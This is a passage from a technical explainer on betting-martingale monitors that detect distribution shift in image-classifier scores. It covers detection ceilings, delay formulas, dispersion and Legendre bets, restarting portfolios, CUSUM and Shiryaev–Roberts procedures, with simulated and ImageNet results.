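Comparing two cases shows why. In the first, the reference set contains 1,000 clear photographs and the stream is foggy. In the second, nothing has changed over time. A tiny share c of all photographs are copies of those same 1,000 clear pictures, and the rest have always been foggy. Drawing exactly those 1,000 pictures as the reference set is then extremely unlikely but possible, and the requirement covers every possible reference set, so the alarm probability must be at most α. As c shrinks, any finite stretch of the second stream becomes indistinguishable from the first, so the alarm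 probability in the first case can't exceed α either.

A useful monitor must therefore give up its false-alarm guarantee in some very rare cases. The penalised test's guarantee excludes up to a fraction δ of reference sets. For the growing pool and the predictive rank martingale, the guarantee holds on average over reference sets, so low false-alarm rates on good sets can offset high rates on bad ones.

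### What n reference images can ever reveal

Even a marginal guarantee limits the probability of detecting a shift. Suppose the stream has shifted from P to Q before the first image. With enough images, the monitor can estimate Q as precisely as needed, but it still has only n scores from P. If the reference scores had also come from Q, there would be no shift and any alarm would be false. The stream looks the same in both cases, so only the n reference scores can distinguish them. Even if the monitor runs forever, its probability of raising an alarm is therefore no higher than the power of the best level-α test on n scores.

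For scores from a bell curve with standard deviation 1 that moves by μ, Kuang and Xia calculate the ceiling as

Φ(√n × |μ| − z),

where Φ is the distribution function of the standard bell curve and z is its 1 − α quantile, 1.645 for α = 0.05. For a shift of 0.5 and n = 20, this is Φ(2.236 − 1.645), or about 0.72. More than a quarter of such shifts must go undetected, whatever the bet.

| Reference images n | Ceiling for a shift of 0.5 | Ceiling for a shift of 0.1 |
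|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| 100 | above 0.999 | 0.26 |
| 500 | practically 1 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | practically 1 | 0.94 |

The ceiling applies to every method that keeps its false-alarm probability at or below 0.05 for all score distributions. The penalised test at its published settings has an overall bound of 0.145, which gives a ceiling of 0.88 at n = 20 and a shift of 0.5. In practice the test would miss most of these shifts, because the displacement of 0.14 is smaller than the half-width of 0.27.

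This also explains why the signal has to fade in the growing pool and the predictive rank martingale. If it stayed constant, capital would grow without limit under even a slight shift, and the monitor would exceed the ceiling. The penalised test keeps a constant signal by ignoring shifts smaller than its band.

The t0 clean images that arrive before the shift also carry information about P, so they raise the ceiling, and n + t0 replaces n in the argument. A monitor that started with 20 reference images and has since received 480 clean ones faces the same limit as one that started with 500. The growing pool and the predictive rank martingale can use this information, but the penalised test's band keeps its original width.

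## How delay depends on the size and kind of shift

A larger reference set raises the chance that a monitor ever detects a shift, but its users also need to know how many bad images will get through first. The simplest case is a shift that is present from the first image, with a monitor that knows F exactly and always bets the best stake. Its log capital grows by about 6m² per image and has to reach ln(1/α), so

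delay ≈ ln(1/α) / (6m²).

Kuang and Xia point out that, for a displacement m, 1/2 + m is the probability that a shifted image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. The table also gives the size of each shift in standard deviations, for scores that follow a bell curve.

| m | Chance that a shifted image outscores a clean one | Bell-curve shift | Delay at α = 0.05 | Delay at α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
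| 0.01 | 51% | 0.035 | 5,000 images | 7,700 images |
| 0.02 | 52% | 0.07 | 1,250 | 1,900 |
| 0.05 | 55% | 0.18 | 200 | 310 |
| 0.1 | 60% | 0.36 | 50 | 77 |

Lowering α from 0.05 to 0.01 lengthens the delay by only about half, while halving m quadruples it. A roadside camera that takes one image a second takes 5,000 images in under an hour and a half, but a scanner that produces 40 images a day would need four months.

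These delays are averages, and individual runs vary a lot. If we treat log capital as a random walk with a steady drift, then at m = 0.05 and α = 0.05 half of all runs raise the alarm within about 150 images, but one in ten takes more than 400.

The formula also leaves out the delay added by learning the stake. A monitor that splits its capital over a grid of 41 stakes can need up to 3.7 more in log capital, which would lengthen the average delay at m = 0.05 from 200 images to about 450.

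### Proved bounds on the delay

For the penalised test, which deducts the band half-width ε from every bet, the quantity that matters is the displacement left after that deduction:

Δ = |E[u] − 1/2| − ε,

where u is the rank of a shifted image in the actual reference set. Shaer and colleagues prove that if Δ is positive, the test is certain to raise an alarm eventually, and that its expected delay is at most of order

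Δ⁻² ln(1/(αΔ)).

The Δ⁻² comes from the growth rate, as in the simple formula. The extra Δ inside the logarithm comes from the learner's regret, which is at most about 2 ln(1 + 4T) over T images. Since T is roughly proportional to 1/Δ², this regret grows like ln(1/Δ).

Bounds like this show how the delay scales, but they are too loose to use for planning. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* derives explicit constants for its own version of the penalised test. For normally distributed scores that shift by one standard deviation, with 1,000 reference images and α = 0.05, its bound on the average delay is about 11,000 images, while the average delay in its simulation of the same case was 23 images.

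Kuang and Xia prove a bound with the same scaling for the predictive rank martingale, which has no penalty, so m takes the place of Δ. With probability at least 1 − β, the alarm comes within

C × m⁻² × ln(e/(αβ|m|))

images, where C is a fixed constant. The theorem requires the reference set to be at least this large too. The test's signal takes about n images to fade to half its strength, and the proof needs the alarm to come before then. The proof takes C to be at least 2,048, so for m = 0.1 and α = β = 0.05 the theorem covers only monitors with nearly two million reference images or more.

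The expected delay cannot be bounded here, because the ceiling on detection at a fixed n means that some runs never raise an alarm, which makes the average delay infinite.

### When the band hides the shift

If Δ is zero or negative, the penalised test has at most probability α of raising an alarm, however long it runs and however it chooses its stakes. After the shift, a betting factor with stake λ has an average of at most 1 + |λ|Δ, which is no more than 1 when Δ ≤ 0. The capital is therefore still a supermartingale, even though the images have shifted, so Ville's inequality limits the probability of an alarm to α. A test at α = 0.05 would miss the shift at least 95% of the time.

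More reference images help by narrowing the band. At δ = 0.1, the half-width falls below m once n exceeds about 1.5/m², which is 150 images for m = 0.1, 600 for m = 0.05 and 15,000 for m = 0.01. Just above that size the test is still very slow. Replacing m with Δ in the delay formula gives these averages for α = 0.05:

| Reference images n | Delay at m = 0.05 | Delay at m = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | not detectable | not detectable |
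| 500 | not detectable | 240 images |
| 1,000 | 3,900 images | 130 |
| 4,000 | 530 | 77 |
| 16,000 | 310 | 61 |
| F known exactly | 200 | 50 |

The entry of 3,900 understates the delay for some users. With 1,000 reference images, sampling error moves the mean rank by about 0.009 in either direction, while Δ is only 0.011. For roughly one reference set in nine, this error would make Δ negative and the shift undetectable.

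The same thing happens with real images. Penalised tests often missed brightness corruptions when they had 100 or 250 reference images, and *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* attributes these misses to the width of the band.

### Simulated sudden shifts

The standard simulation draws 1,000 reference scores from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, followed by a stream whose mean is higher throughout. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* ran this simulation 100 times for each of three shifts, at α = 0.05. It also included a bettor who knows the whole stream in advance and uses the fixed stake that earns the most over it. Dividing that bettor's final log capital by the 4,500 values in the stream gives a measured growth rate to compare with the theory.

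| Shift of the mean | m | Growth predicted by 6Δ² | Growth measured | Median delay, best fixed stake | Median delay, penalised test | Median delay, growing pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 10 | 24 | 31 |
| 1.5 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 7 | 13 | 21 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 6 | 11 | 17 |

The approximation is 14% too high for the smallest shift and 69% too high for the largest. All three shifts are far beyond m = 0.1, where the 6m² rule stops being reliable, so the simulation provides little evidence about the mild shifts that take hundreds or thousands of images to detect.

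The penalised test takes about twice as long as the best fixed stake, partly because its learner uses only half of the legal range of stakes. For a shift of 1, this limits its long-run growth to 0.17 per value. At that rate, it takes 18 values to reach a log capital of 3.0, compared with 12 for the best stake, and learning accounts for most of the remaining delay. For a shift of 2, the limit explains nearly all of the extra delay. No betting factor can exceed 1.43 and the first bet is always zero, so the earliest possible alarm is at the tenth value, and the median alarm was at the eleventh.

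Kuang and Xia repeated these simulations 1,000 times and recorded how many values it took for 80% of runs to raise an alarm, which is a stricter measure than the median. For the three shifts, the predictive rank martingale needed 24, 15 and 11 values, the penalised test needed 30, 17 and 13, and the growing pool needed 37, 24 and 19. The predictive rank martingale was faster than the penalised test each time, but for shifts this large the difference was only two to six images.

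### Gradual drift

Many real shifts build up slowly. Suppose the displacement rises steadily by c per image, so that m = ct at image t. A monitor that always bets the best current stake then gains about 6c²t² at image t, which adds up to 2c²t³. Setting this equal to ln(1/α) gives

delay ≈ (ln(1/α) / (2c²))^(1/3).

The cube root makes the delay much less sensitive to the speed of the drift and to α. Doubling the speed shortens the delay by 37%, and lowering α from 0.05 to 0.01 lengthens it by 15%.

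*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* also simulated drift, with 2,000 reference scores and a mean that rose by 0.015, 0.03 or 0.05 standard deviations per value. The penalised test had median delays of 64, 43 and 33 values. The formula predicts that the delay falls by a factor of 2.2 from the slowest drift to the fastest, and the simulated median fell by a factor of 1.9. The mean had moved by about 1.0, 1.3 and 1.65 standard deviations by the time of the alarm, so the monitor caught the slower drifts after a smaller total shift.

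On the slowest drift, the fixed stake that was best in hindsight needed 76 values to detect the shift, more than the penalised test needed. That stake suits the large displacement late in the stream but is too aggressive at the start. A learner that raises its stake as the evidence grows does better.

Even the slowest of these simulated drifts moves the scores by one standard deviation in 67 images, while dirt might take months to build up on a lens. If the mean rose by one millionth of a standard deviation per image, a penalised test with 2,000 reference images would have no positive signal for the first 97,000 images, because the shift would still be inside the band. The simulated drifts leave the band within about seven images, so the simulations hardly test this delay.

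### Shifts that leave the mean rank at 1/2

So far the size of the shift has meant the size of m, but some large shifts have m = 0. Suppose a hospital's new scanner gives sharper images of thin patients and noisier images of heavy ones. The classifier becomes more confident about the thin patients and less confident about the heavy ones. The ranks move towards 0 and 1, but their average can stay at 1/2.

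The cancellation is exact for symmetric distributions. If scores follow a bell curve around 0 and the shift widens the curve, a score of x is still as likely as −x. Their ranks add up to 1, so the mean rank is 1/2 for any width. The linear bet therefore remains fair, and its alarm probability never exceeds α.

Kuang and Xia tested three symmetric shifts of this kind, with 1,000 reference scores from a standard bell curve:

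- a bell curve 1.5 times as wide
- a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavier tails than a bell curve
- a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which also has heavier tails

They scaled the last two to have the same variance as the reference scores, so only the shape of the distribution changed. After 1,000 shifted values, the penalised test, the growing pool and the predictive rank martingale with a linear bet all had detection probabilities near zero.

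The fix is to bet on how far each rank is from the middle. The dispersion score of a rank u is

|2u − 1| − 1/2.

Ranks of 0.1 and 0.9 both get 0.3, and a rank of 0.5 gets −0.5. If u is uniform, |2u − 1| is uniform too, since folding a uniform distribution in half and stretching it back to full length leaves it uniform. A known F therefore lets the monitor use the familiar bet on the folded rank,

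b = 1 + λ(|2u − 1| − 1/2),

with the same limits on λ and the same false-alarm bound. The approximate delay formula carries over as well, with the average dispersion score in place of m. With a finite reference set, Kuang and Xia subtract the exact predicted mean of the folded rank instead of 1/2.

For a bell curve that becomes σ times as wide, they derive an average dispersion score of 2 arctan(σ)/π − 1/2. The table gives the average score for each of their three shifts and the delay the formula predicts at α = 0.05 if F is known.

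| Shifted scores | Average dispersion score | Predicted delay |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, 1.5 times as wide | +0.126 | 32 values |
| Laplace, same variance | −0.072 | 95 |
| t with three degrees of freedom, same variance | −0.107 | 44 |

The last two averages are negative despite the heavy tails, because a sharp peak also puts more scores near the middle. A learner that allows negative stakes can profit from either sign. In the simulation, the dispersion bet detected all three shifts with probability close to 1 within 1,000 values.

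Adding this bet to the penalised test would require doubling the penalty, because folding doubles distances. An error of up to ε in the rank becomes an error of up to 2ε in the folded rank.

### Running both bets

The dispersion bet also fails to detect some shifts. If a mild shift makes the density of u a straight line, say from 0.7 at u = 0 to 1.3 at u = 1, the surplus at high ranks exactly offsets the deficit at low ones when the interval is folded. The folded rank is then uniform, just as it would be without a shift.

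A monitor can cover both cases by splitting its starting capital equally between the two bets. Its log capital is then again at most ln 2 below that of the better bet used alone. At α = 0.05, a bet that has to trigger the alarm by itself must grow 40-fold instead of 20-fold, which lengthens the delay by at most about 23% at a steady growth rate.

In practice the added delay was smaller. For the three sudden bell-curve shifts, Kuang and Xia's even split reached 80% detection after 27, 17 and 12 values, compared with 24, 15 and 11 for the linear bet alone. This extra delay is small given that the split also detects shifts that the linear bet misses entirely. With four bets, the penalty rises to ln 4, or up to 46% more delay, so it makes sense to include only bets for shifts that seem likely.

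### Legendre bets

Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Betting on Moments*, builds a more systematic family of bets from the Legendre polynomials, rescaled to the interval from 0 to 1. The first three are

P₁(u) = 2u − 1,

P₂(u) = 6u² − 6u + 1,

P₃(u) = 20u³ − 30u² + 12u − 1.

Each polynomial averages 0 when u is uniform and stays between −1 and 1, so 1 + sP(u) is a fair bet for any stake s from −1 to 1. P₁ gives the linear bet with λ = 2s. P₂ is 1 at both ends and −1/2 in the middle, so it is similar to the dispersion score but smooth. P₃ detects skewness, and higher degrees detect more complicated patterns.

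The polynomials are also orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two different ones averages 0. This yields a simple extension of the 6m² rule for small shifts. Let a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on be the averages of the polynomials after the shift. The highest possible growth rate is then about

(3a₁² + 5a₂² + 7a₃² + …) / 2.

Since a₁ = 2m, the first term is the familiar 6m². The other terms are the growth that a linear bet leaves unused.

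To illustrate the second term, Hallberg Szabadváry simulated ranks from a beta distribution concentrated near 0 and 1, with mean 1/2. Its variance is 0.156, nearly double the 0.083 of uniform ranks (the paper mistakenly calls this a decrease). The degree-1 bet lost capital, while the degree-2 bet's capital grew exponentially.

If a monitor splits its capital evenly among several bets, its capital eventually grows at roughly the rate of the best one. Multiplying the factors together, as in (1 + s₁P₁(u))(1 + s₂P₂(u)), lets the monitor gain growth from both bets. Because P₁ and P₂ are orthogonal, the product of two factors still averages 1 when there is no shift, which keeps the bet fair. With three or more factors, the product no longer averages exactly 1, so the monitor has to divide it by a known constant.

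Finding good stakes for several degrees at once is difficult. Hallberg Szabadváry extends the Simple Jumper, which spreads its capital over a few stakes and keeps redistributing a small share of it. With five stakes per degree and four degrees, there are 625 combinations, and each gets only 1/625 of the redistributed money. Hallberg Szabadváry calls this the jumping tax. An alternative version runs a separate jumper for each degree and multiplies the bets at the jumpers' average stakes. For three degrees, this version needs 15 accounts instead of 125, and its final capital was nearly the same.

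Detection was only modestly faster in a version of Vovk and colleagues' wine test, in which red wines follow white ones. The median delays over 3,000 runs were as follows.

| Alarm threshold | Degree 1 only | Degrees 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86 wines | 83 wines |
| 10,000 | 125 | 112 |
| 1,000,000 | 165 | 141 |

At a threshold of 100, adding the second degree shortens the delay by three wines. The reduction is larger at higher thresholds, because the faster growth has more time to accumulate. These wines shift the mean rank strongly, so the linear bet already does well on them. The better reason to add a second degree is that it protects against shifts with m near 0.

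The extra bets also lose more capital when there is no shift. In a separate test on 4,898 randomly shuffled wines, the degree-1 monitor ended with about 10⁻⁸ of its starting capital, the product of degrees 1 and 2 with 10⁻¹⁴, and the product of all three with 10⁻¹⁸. Hallberg Szabadváry considers the additional loss acceptable. It does no harm if the shift is present from the start, but a monitor that has already processed 5,000 images without a shift would have to regain all the lost capital before it could raise an alarm.

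## Shifts that come after a long quiet period

A scanner may work normally for months before it starts to degrade. By then, a betting monitor has lost capital on thousands of clean images, and it bases its stake on so much clean data that new images barely change it. Both effects slow detection. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, by Liu, Prinster and Orabona, measures the delay with 1,000 reference scores from a bell curve and t0 clean scores before a shift of one standard deviation. At α = 0.05, the penalised test's median delay rose from 24 images at t0 = 0 to 216 at t0 = 4,000.

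### How the capital drains away

Eliades and Papadopoulos (2021), in *A Betting Function for addressing Concept Drift with Conformal Martingales*, prove that when a monitor repeats the same bet on clean data, its capital tends to zero, unless the bet stakes none of the capital.

Vovk and colleagues simulated the Simple Jumper, which spreads its capital over stakes of −1, 0 and 1, in 100,000 runs of a million clean ranks each. The median final capital was 10^−1720, a loss of about 0.004 in log capital per image. A constant stake of 0.3 would lose as much.

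Such small numbers also cause a software problem. The smallest positive number that double-precision arithmetic can store is about 5 × 10^−324, and the Jumper's capital falls to that level before image 200,000. A camera that takes one image a second reaches image 200,000 in just over two days. Once the capital reaches this limit, the stored value can't fall any further, and statistics computed from it are wrong. Storing the logarithm of the capital avoids this.

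### A fixed stake needs time in proportion to t0

Suppose a shift with m = 0.05 follows 4,000 clean images, and the reference distribution is known exactly. With a fixed stake λ, the monitor loses about λ²/24 in log capital per clean image and gains about λm − λ²/24 per shifted one. At the best stake for this shift, λ = 0.6, both amounts are about 0.015, so the monitor needs about 4,000 shifted images to recover what it lost on the clean ones.

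| Fixed stake | Log capital lost in the quiet period | Images to win it back | Further images to reach 20 | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 60 | 4,000 | 200 | 4,200 |
| 0.12 | 2.4 | 440 | 560 | 1,000 |
| 0.03 | 0.15 | 100 | 2,050 | 2,150 |

A stake of 0.12 is about the best compromise for this quiet period, but a longer quiet period would need a smaller stake. Nobody knows t0 in advance, and for any given stake the delay grows linearly with t0.

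The penalised test loses more, because a fixed stake pays the penalty on every clean image too. Liu, Prinster and Orabona prove that its expected delay is at least

(1 − α) × t0 × (ε − |false displacement|) / Δ,

where the false displacement is the error in the mean rank of clean images, and Δ is the signal left after the penalty. In their simulation, ε is 0.039 and Δ is about 0.22. With no false displacement, a fixed stake would therefore need at least 660 images after 4,000 clean ones.

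### A learned stake moves slowly

The penalised test needed only 216 images because it adjusts its stake as images arrive. It uses the online Newton step, which divides each adjustment by the sum of past squared slopes. After 4,000 clean images that sum is about 333 (4,000/12), so a typical shifted image in this simulation moves the stake by less than 0.003.

Shaer and colleagues tried to protect the capital in two ways. One is their rule against small bets, which they call clipping. The other is a warm-up period in which the learner runs but the monitor doesn't bet, which avoids losses from the learner's large early swings.

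These rules do protect the capital. In the simulations, the median log capital was between −1 and 0 at the time of the shift, so there was little to win back. But clipping adds to the delay caused by the slow stake. The monitor doesn't bet until the proposed stake passes about 0.2, and the stake grows by less than 0.003 per shifted image, so the wait is more than 60 images. This wait is proportional to t0 because the sum of squares is proportional to t0. Over the range tested, the median delay grew by about 43 images for every 1,000 clean images.

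A lower clipping threshold would shorten the wait but lose more capital beforehand. For photographs, Shaer and colleagues used a threshold about half as large as for simulated scores, and a warm-up of 50 images instead of 100. The right settings depend on how long the quiet period lasts, which the user doesn't know.

Kuang and Xia prove a better bound for the predictive rank martingale, whose learner doesn't clip. With a large enough reference set, the delay is at most of order

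r + √(t0 × r), with r = m⁻² ln(e(t0 + 1)/(αβ|m|)),

with probability at least 1 − α − β. Growth with the square root of t0 is much slower than linear growth, but still substantial. Their simulations included shifts of two standard deviations after about 200, 600 and 4,000 clean scores. In all nine of their settings, immediate and gradual shifts among them, the linear version reached 80% detection with 10% to 23% fewer images than the penalised test.

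### Betting only when a paper account is winning

Eliades and Papadopoulos first tried to stop the capital from collapsing by not letting it fall below a small minimum. This broke the false-alarm guarantee because each top-up adds capital that was not won by betting. The capital then averages more than 1 on clean data, so Ville's inequality no longer applies.

The replacement, the Cautious betting function, keeps two accounts. One bets hypothetical capital on every image. The other holds the real capital and copies those bets only when the hypothetical capital has risen by more than a chosen ratio from its lowest point in a recent window. This decision uses only past ranks, so the real bets stay fair and the false-alarm guarantee holds.

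If the ratio is 10, the real account misses the first tenfold gain after a shift. That gain is 2.3 in log capital and takes about 150 images at the best stake for m = 0.05. A lower ratio misses less of the gain but allows more losing bets on clean data.

The method also doesn't make the paper account adapt any faster. One version bets with a histogram of all past ranks. If 100 shifted images follow 4,000 clean ones, they make up only 2.4% of that histogram, so the bet is very close to no bet. Eliades and Papadopoulos also offer a version that fits a smooth curve to recent ranks only, which can adapt sooner.

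### A new bettor at every image

Liu, Prinster and Orabona solve both problems by starting a new bettor at every image. The bettor that starts just after the shift has lost no money on the earlier images and has not adapted its bets to them.

They first rewrite the penalised bet as an investment in three assets. Cash always keeps its value. The "up" asset is the largest allowed bet on high ranks, and the "down" asset is the largest allowed bet on low ranks, both after the penalty. With 1,000 reference images, the payoffs per unit invested are:

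| Rank value u | Cash | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.67 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.19 | 1.67 |

A portfolio of 70% cash and 30% "up" multiplies the capital by 0.7 + 0.3 × 1.67 = 1.20 when u is 0.9, the same result as the penalised bet with a stake of 0.56. The advantage of the portfolio form is that its payoff is linear in its three weights, whereas the penalty |λ|ε has a kink at λ = 0 that Shaer and colleagues had to smooth for their learner. Cover's universal portfolio, which averages over all fixed portfolios weighted by their past success, therefore works without a step size or any other setting.

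A portfolio that holds both "up" and "down" bets is penalized for each, even though the bets partly cancel. The monitor therefore uses the portfolio only to choose the net stake, and applies the penalty once, to that stake. In the simulations, this raised the alarm a median of three images earlier.

The restarts share a single unit of capital. The bettor that starts at image s gets

π_s = ln 2 × (1/ln(s + 1) − 1/ln(s + 2)),

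holds it in cash until then, and afterwards runs its own universal portfolio. The shares add up to 1, so the total is a valid supermartingale for any reference set whose band holds, and the false-alarm bound is the same as for the penalised test. The first bettor gets 37% of the capital and the second 13%. The shares then fall only slightly faster than 1/s, so after 4,000 images more than 8% of the capital is still waiting for later bettors.

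The table gives median delays over 100 runs. The drift raises the mean by 0.015 standard deviations per image, with 2,000 reference scores.

| Change | t0 | Penalised test | Growing pool | Restarting portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean up by 1 | 0 | 24 | 31 | 22 |
| Mean up by 1 | 600 | 73 | 84 | 48 |
| Mean up by 1 | 4,000 | 216 | 227 | 54 |
| Mean up by 2 | 0 | 11 | 17 | 12 |
| Mean up by 2 | 4,000 | 122 | 141 | 30 |
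| Slow drift | 0 | 64 | 67 | 65 |
| Slow drift | 4,000 | 179 | 197 | 88 |

Restarting helps little after a short quiet period. With 200 clean scores before a shift of one standard deviation, the restarting portfolio needed 43 images to detect the shift and the penalised test needed 44. After 4,000 clean scores, the restarting portfolio was four times as fast as the penalised test on sudden shifts and twice as fast on the slow drift. On 1,100 clean streams of 4,500 scores, with reference sets of 10 to 5,000, the restarting portfolio raised two false alarms and the penalised test raised three.

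### What a late restart costs

The bettor that starts at image 4,001 gets about 1/400,000 of the capital. Its log capital has to grow by 12.9 to offset this small share, and by another 3.0 to reach the threshold of 20. For a shift with m = 0.05 and a known reference distribution, the growth of 12.9 would take about 860 images at the best stake.

The actual penalty is usually smaller, because bettors that started shortly before the shift also contribute. About 100 of them started within the last 100 clean images and have had little time to lose money. In the simulation with a shift of one standard deviation, the median delay was 32 images longer at t0 = 4,000 than at t0 = 0. At the best stake's growth rate of 0.26 per image, 32 images correspond to about 8 units.

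The delay also grows very slowly with t0. In this simulation, it rose by 3.8 images, which corresponds to one unit of log capital, each time t0 grew by a factor of e (about 2.7).

The direct method for the exact calculation stores t(t + 1)/2 coefficients at image t and updates all of them, so its total running time grows with the cube of the number of images. A faster algorithm processes images in blocks, and its running time grows only slightly faster than the square. On one processor core, the direct method took 242 seconds to process 12,000 images and the faster one took 43 seconds, but peak memory rose from 0.8 to 7.8 GiB. A machine with 32 GiB can run the faster method for roughly 20,000 images, which a camera taking one image a second produces in under six hours.

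A fixed grid of stakes would avoid this cost. For each stake λ on the grid, the monitor keeps one number B, which starts at π₁ and changes after image t to

new B = b(λ) × B + π_{t+1},

where b(λ) is the penalised betting factor. The capital after image t is the average of b(λ) × B over the grid, plus the money set aside for later bettors. This is still a valid supermartingale. Its computation per image and its memory use stay constant, and with the 41 stakes described earlier, the grid again costs at most 3.7 in log capital. Liu, Prinster and Orabona used the exact mixture in their experiments, so their measured delays don't apply directly to this cheaper version.

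### Why some slowdown is unavoidable

No method can avoid growth with ln t0 if the probability of ever raising a false alarm has to stay at or below α. Liu, Prinster and Orabona prove this even for a monitor that knows the distributions before and after the shift. For every large t, there is a shift time between t and 2t at which the expected delay is at least about

(1 − α)² × ln(t/α) / (4K),

up to a smaller correction that grows like ln ln t. Here K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the shifted scores from the clean ones, the highest growth rate that any bet on the scores could reach.

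A shift that comes after a long quiet period can take more evidence to detect because the monitor has to spread its false-alarm probability α over its whole life. Suppose images 4,000 to 8,000 are divided into 80 windows of 50. On clean data, the probabilities of a first alarm in each window add up to at most α = 0.05, so in at least one window the probability is at most 0.05/80, or 1 in 1,600. To detect a shift reliably within that window, the monitor needs evidence equivalent to a log capital of about ln 1,600 = 7.4, instead of ln(1/α) = 3.0. Doubling the number of windows adds 0.7.

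The proved bound on the restarting portfolio's delay also grows like ln t0, so no method can improve on this growth by more than a constant factor, although the constants in the two bounds are far apart.

### Average run length: a new unit of money for every image

The slowdown disappears if the user accepts occasional false alarms. The average run length is the expected number of clean images before a false alarm. A monitor that only has to keep this number above a target c doesn't need to become stricter over time, but it will eventually raise a false alarm.

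The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, from the 1960s, can be pictured as a sponsor who gives the monitor one new unit of play money before every image. The monitor bets everything it has, so its total R changes to

new R = b × (R + 1), starting from R = 0,

and it raises an alarm when R reaches c. On clean data each unit stays fair, so R averages n after n images. Since the monitor holds at least c at the alarm, the sponsor must have paid in at least c units on average, and the average run length is therefore at least c.

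CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, keeps only the most successful starting point:

new C = b × max(C, 1).

C is never larger than R, so with the same threshold CUSUM raises its alarm no earlier, and its average run length is also at least c. The 1 in the formula is a floor on the capital. It keeps at least one unit at stake on every image, so losses from a long quiet period can't accumulate. The same kind of floor invalidated Eliades and Papadopoulos's first remedy, but it is valid here because the guarantee is weaker.

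*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) extends both procedures to cases where the distributions before and after the shift are only partly known. An e-detector is a non-negative process whose expected value at any stopping time, on unshifted data, is at most the expected number of observations by then. With a threshold of 1/α, its average run length is at least 1/α, even if the data are not independent draws from one distribution. The penalised bet fits this framework if the confidence band holds, because its factors then average at most 1 on clean images.

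The monitor still needs a stake that doesn't adapt too slowly. It can average several e-detectors with different fixed stakes, which gives another e-detector. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) notes that each e-detector in the average needs only constant computation and memory. With a grid of stakes, the calculation is almost the same as for the restarting portfolio, except that each new bettor gets a full unit instead of a shrinking share of one.

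### How the two guarantees behave in practice

Vovk and colleagues ran the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure on clean ranks with a threshold of one million. In 100,000 simulations, the first false alarm came after 1.125 million images on average, slightly above the target because R overshoots the threshold. A quarter of the simulations had a false alarm within 320,000 images, and another quarter took more than 1.56 million.

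If the monitor's lifetime is known, these procedures can also bound the probability of any false alarm during it. The expected value of R after N images is N, so the probability that R reaches c by then is at most N/c. A threshold of N/α therefore keeps the false-alarm probability over N images at or below α. For a million images and α = 0.01, that threshold is 100 million, or 18.4 in log capital.

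Simulation can give a much lower threshold, because clean ranks are uniformly distributed for every classifier when F is known or the pool grows. For CUSUM with the Simple Jumper, Vovk and colleagues found that a threshold of 400,000, or 12.9 in log capital, keeps the probability of a false alarm within a million images below 1%.

Such a fixed threshold is too strict for early shifts. Vovk and colleagues suggest a rising threshold of 4n at image n, which also keeps the false-alarm probability below 1% over a million images. By their calculation, the ordinary rule of stopping at a capital of 100 is best for roughly the first 900 images, the rising threshold is best from then until image 100,000, and the fixed threshold is best after that. A monitor that uses all three rules has a false-alarm probability of at most 3%.

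Their wine test supports the first of these boundaries. Red wines followed 1,000 white ones, and the score was the signed error of a random forest's quality prediction. The median delay was 70 wines for the ordinary rule, with a threshold of 100, and 68 for CUSUM, with a threshold of 10,000. By the time the red wines arrived, the Jumper would typically have fallen by a factor of about 50, so it had to rise about 5,000-fold to reach the ordinary rule's threshold, not far from the 10,000-fold rise required for CUSUM.

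### A scanner and a roadside camera

Suppose a hospital scanner produces 40 images a day, and every alarm takes it out of service for an inspection. The hospital wants at most a 1% chance of ever having a false alarm, so it uses restarting bettors with a threshold of 100. For a shift with m = 0.1, a known reference distribution and the best stake, log capital grows by 0.06 per image. To detect a shift that comes after 100 days, log capital must grow by 12.9 + 4.6 = 17.5, which takes about 290 images, or a week. If the shift comes after ten years, log capital must grow by 21.8, which takes nine days, only two days longer.

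Now suppose a roadside camera records one image a second. A false alarm takes an operator a minute to check against the footage, and one a month is acceptable. The Shiryaev–Roberts threshold is then the number of images in 30 days, about 2.6 million, or 14.8 in log capital. Detecting the same shift takes about 250 images, or four minutes, whether the camera has been running for a day or ten years.

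With the scanner's stricter guarantee, the camera would take just under eight minutes to detect a shift that came after a quiet year. The extra four minutes hardly matter for a slowly fogging lens, so the operator might well prefer to avoid the dozen false alarms a year. For a much milder shift with m = 0.01, the choice is harder because the delay is about seven hours with the looser guarantee and thirteen with the stricter one.

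A bound on the probability of ever raising a false alarm suits deployments where an alarm triggers an expensive response, such as withdrawing a model or recalling equipment. When alarms are easy to check and operators reset the monitor after each one, a bound on average run length is more suitable, because repeated resets would use up the false-alarm probability that a lifetime bound allows.

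## Measured detection on ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C

Most of the detection delays so far come from formulas or from simulated normally distributed data. Four sets of experiments have also tested betting monitors on the entropies of real image classifiers. In all four, the corruption starts abruptly and affects every image from then on. This makes the shift easy to detect, so the delays below are closer to a best case than to what an operator should expect if, for example, a camera fogs up slowly.

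### Slightly brighter photographs

The capital of Bar and colleagues' ResNet50 monitor stayed below 1 on clean ImageNet photographs but peaked at 10^200 on the mildest brightness corruption.

That peak, a log capital of 460, is far beyond any alarm threshold, but it allows a rough estimate of the detection delay. The test split holds 37,500 photographs. If the stream used all of them, log capital grew by about 0.0123 per image, which implies a displacement m of about 0.045 by the 6m² rule. At that growth rate, the capital would reach 100 after 375 images, or about 540 allowing for the learner's slow start. If the stream was shorter, the growth was faster and the alarm came sooner.

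This single figure covers one corruption at one severity, and Bar and colleagues use it to illustrate how the capital behaves, not to measure delay. It still shows that even a very mild change is clearly detectable from the entropies, given enough images and 12,500 reference photographs for comparison.

### Fifteen corruptions from the first image

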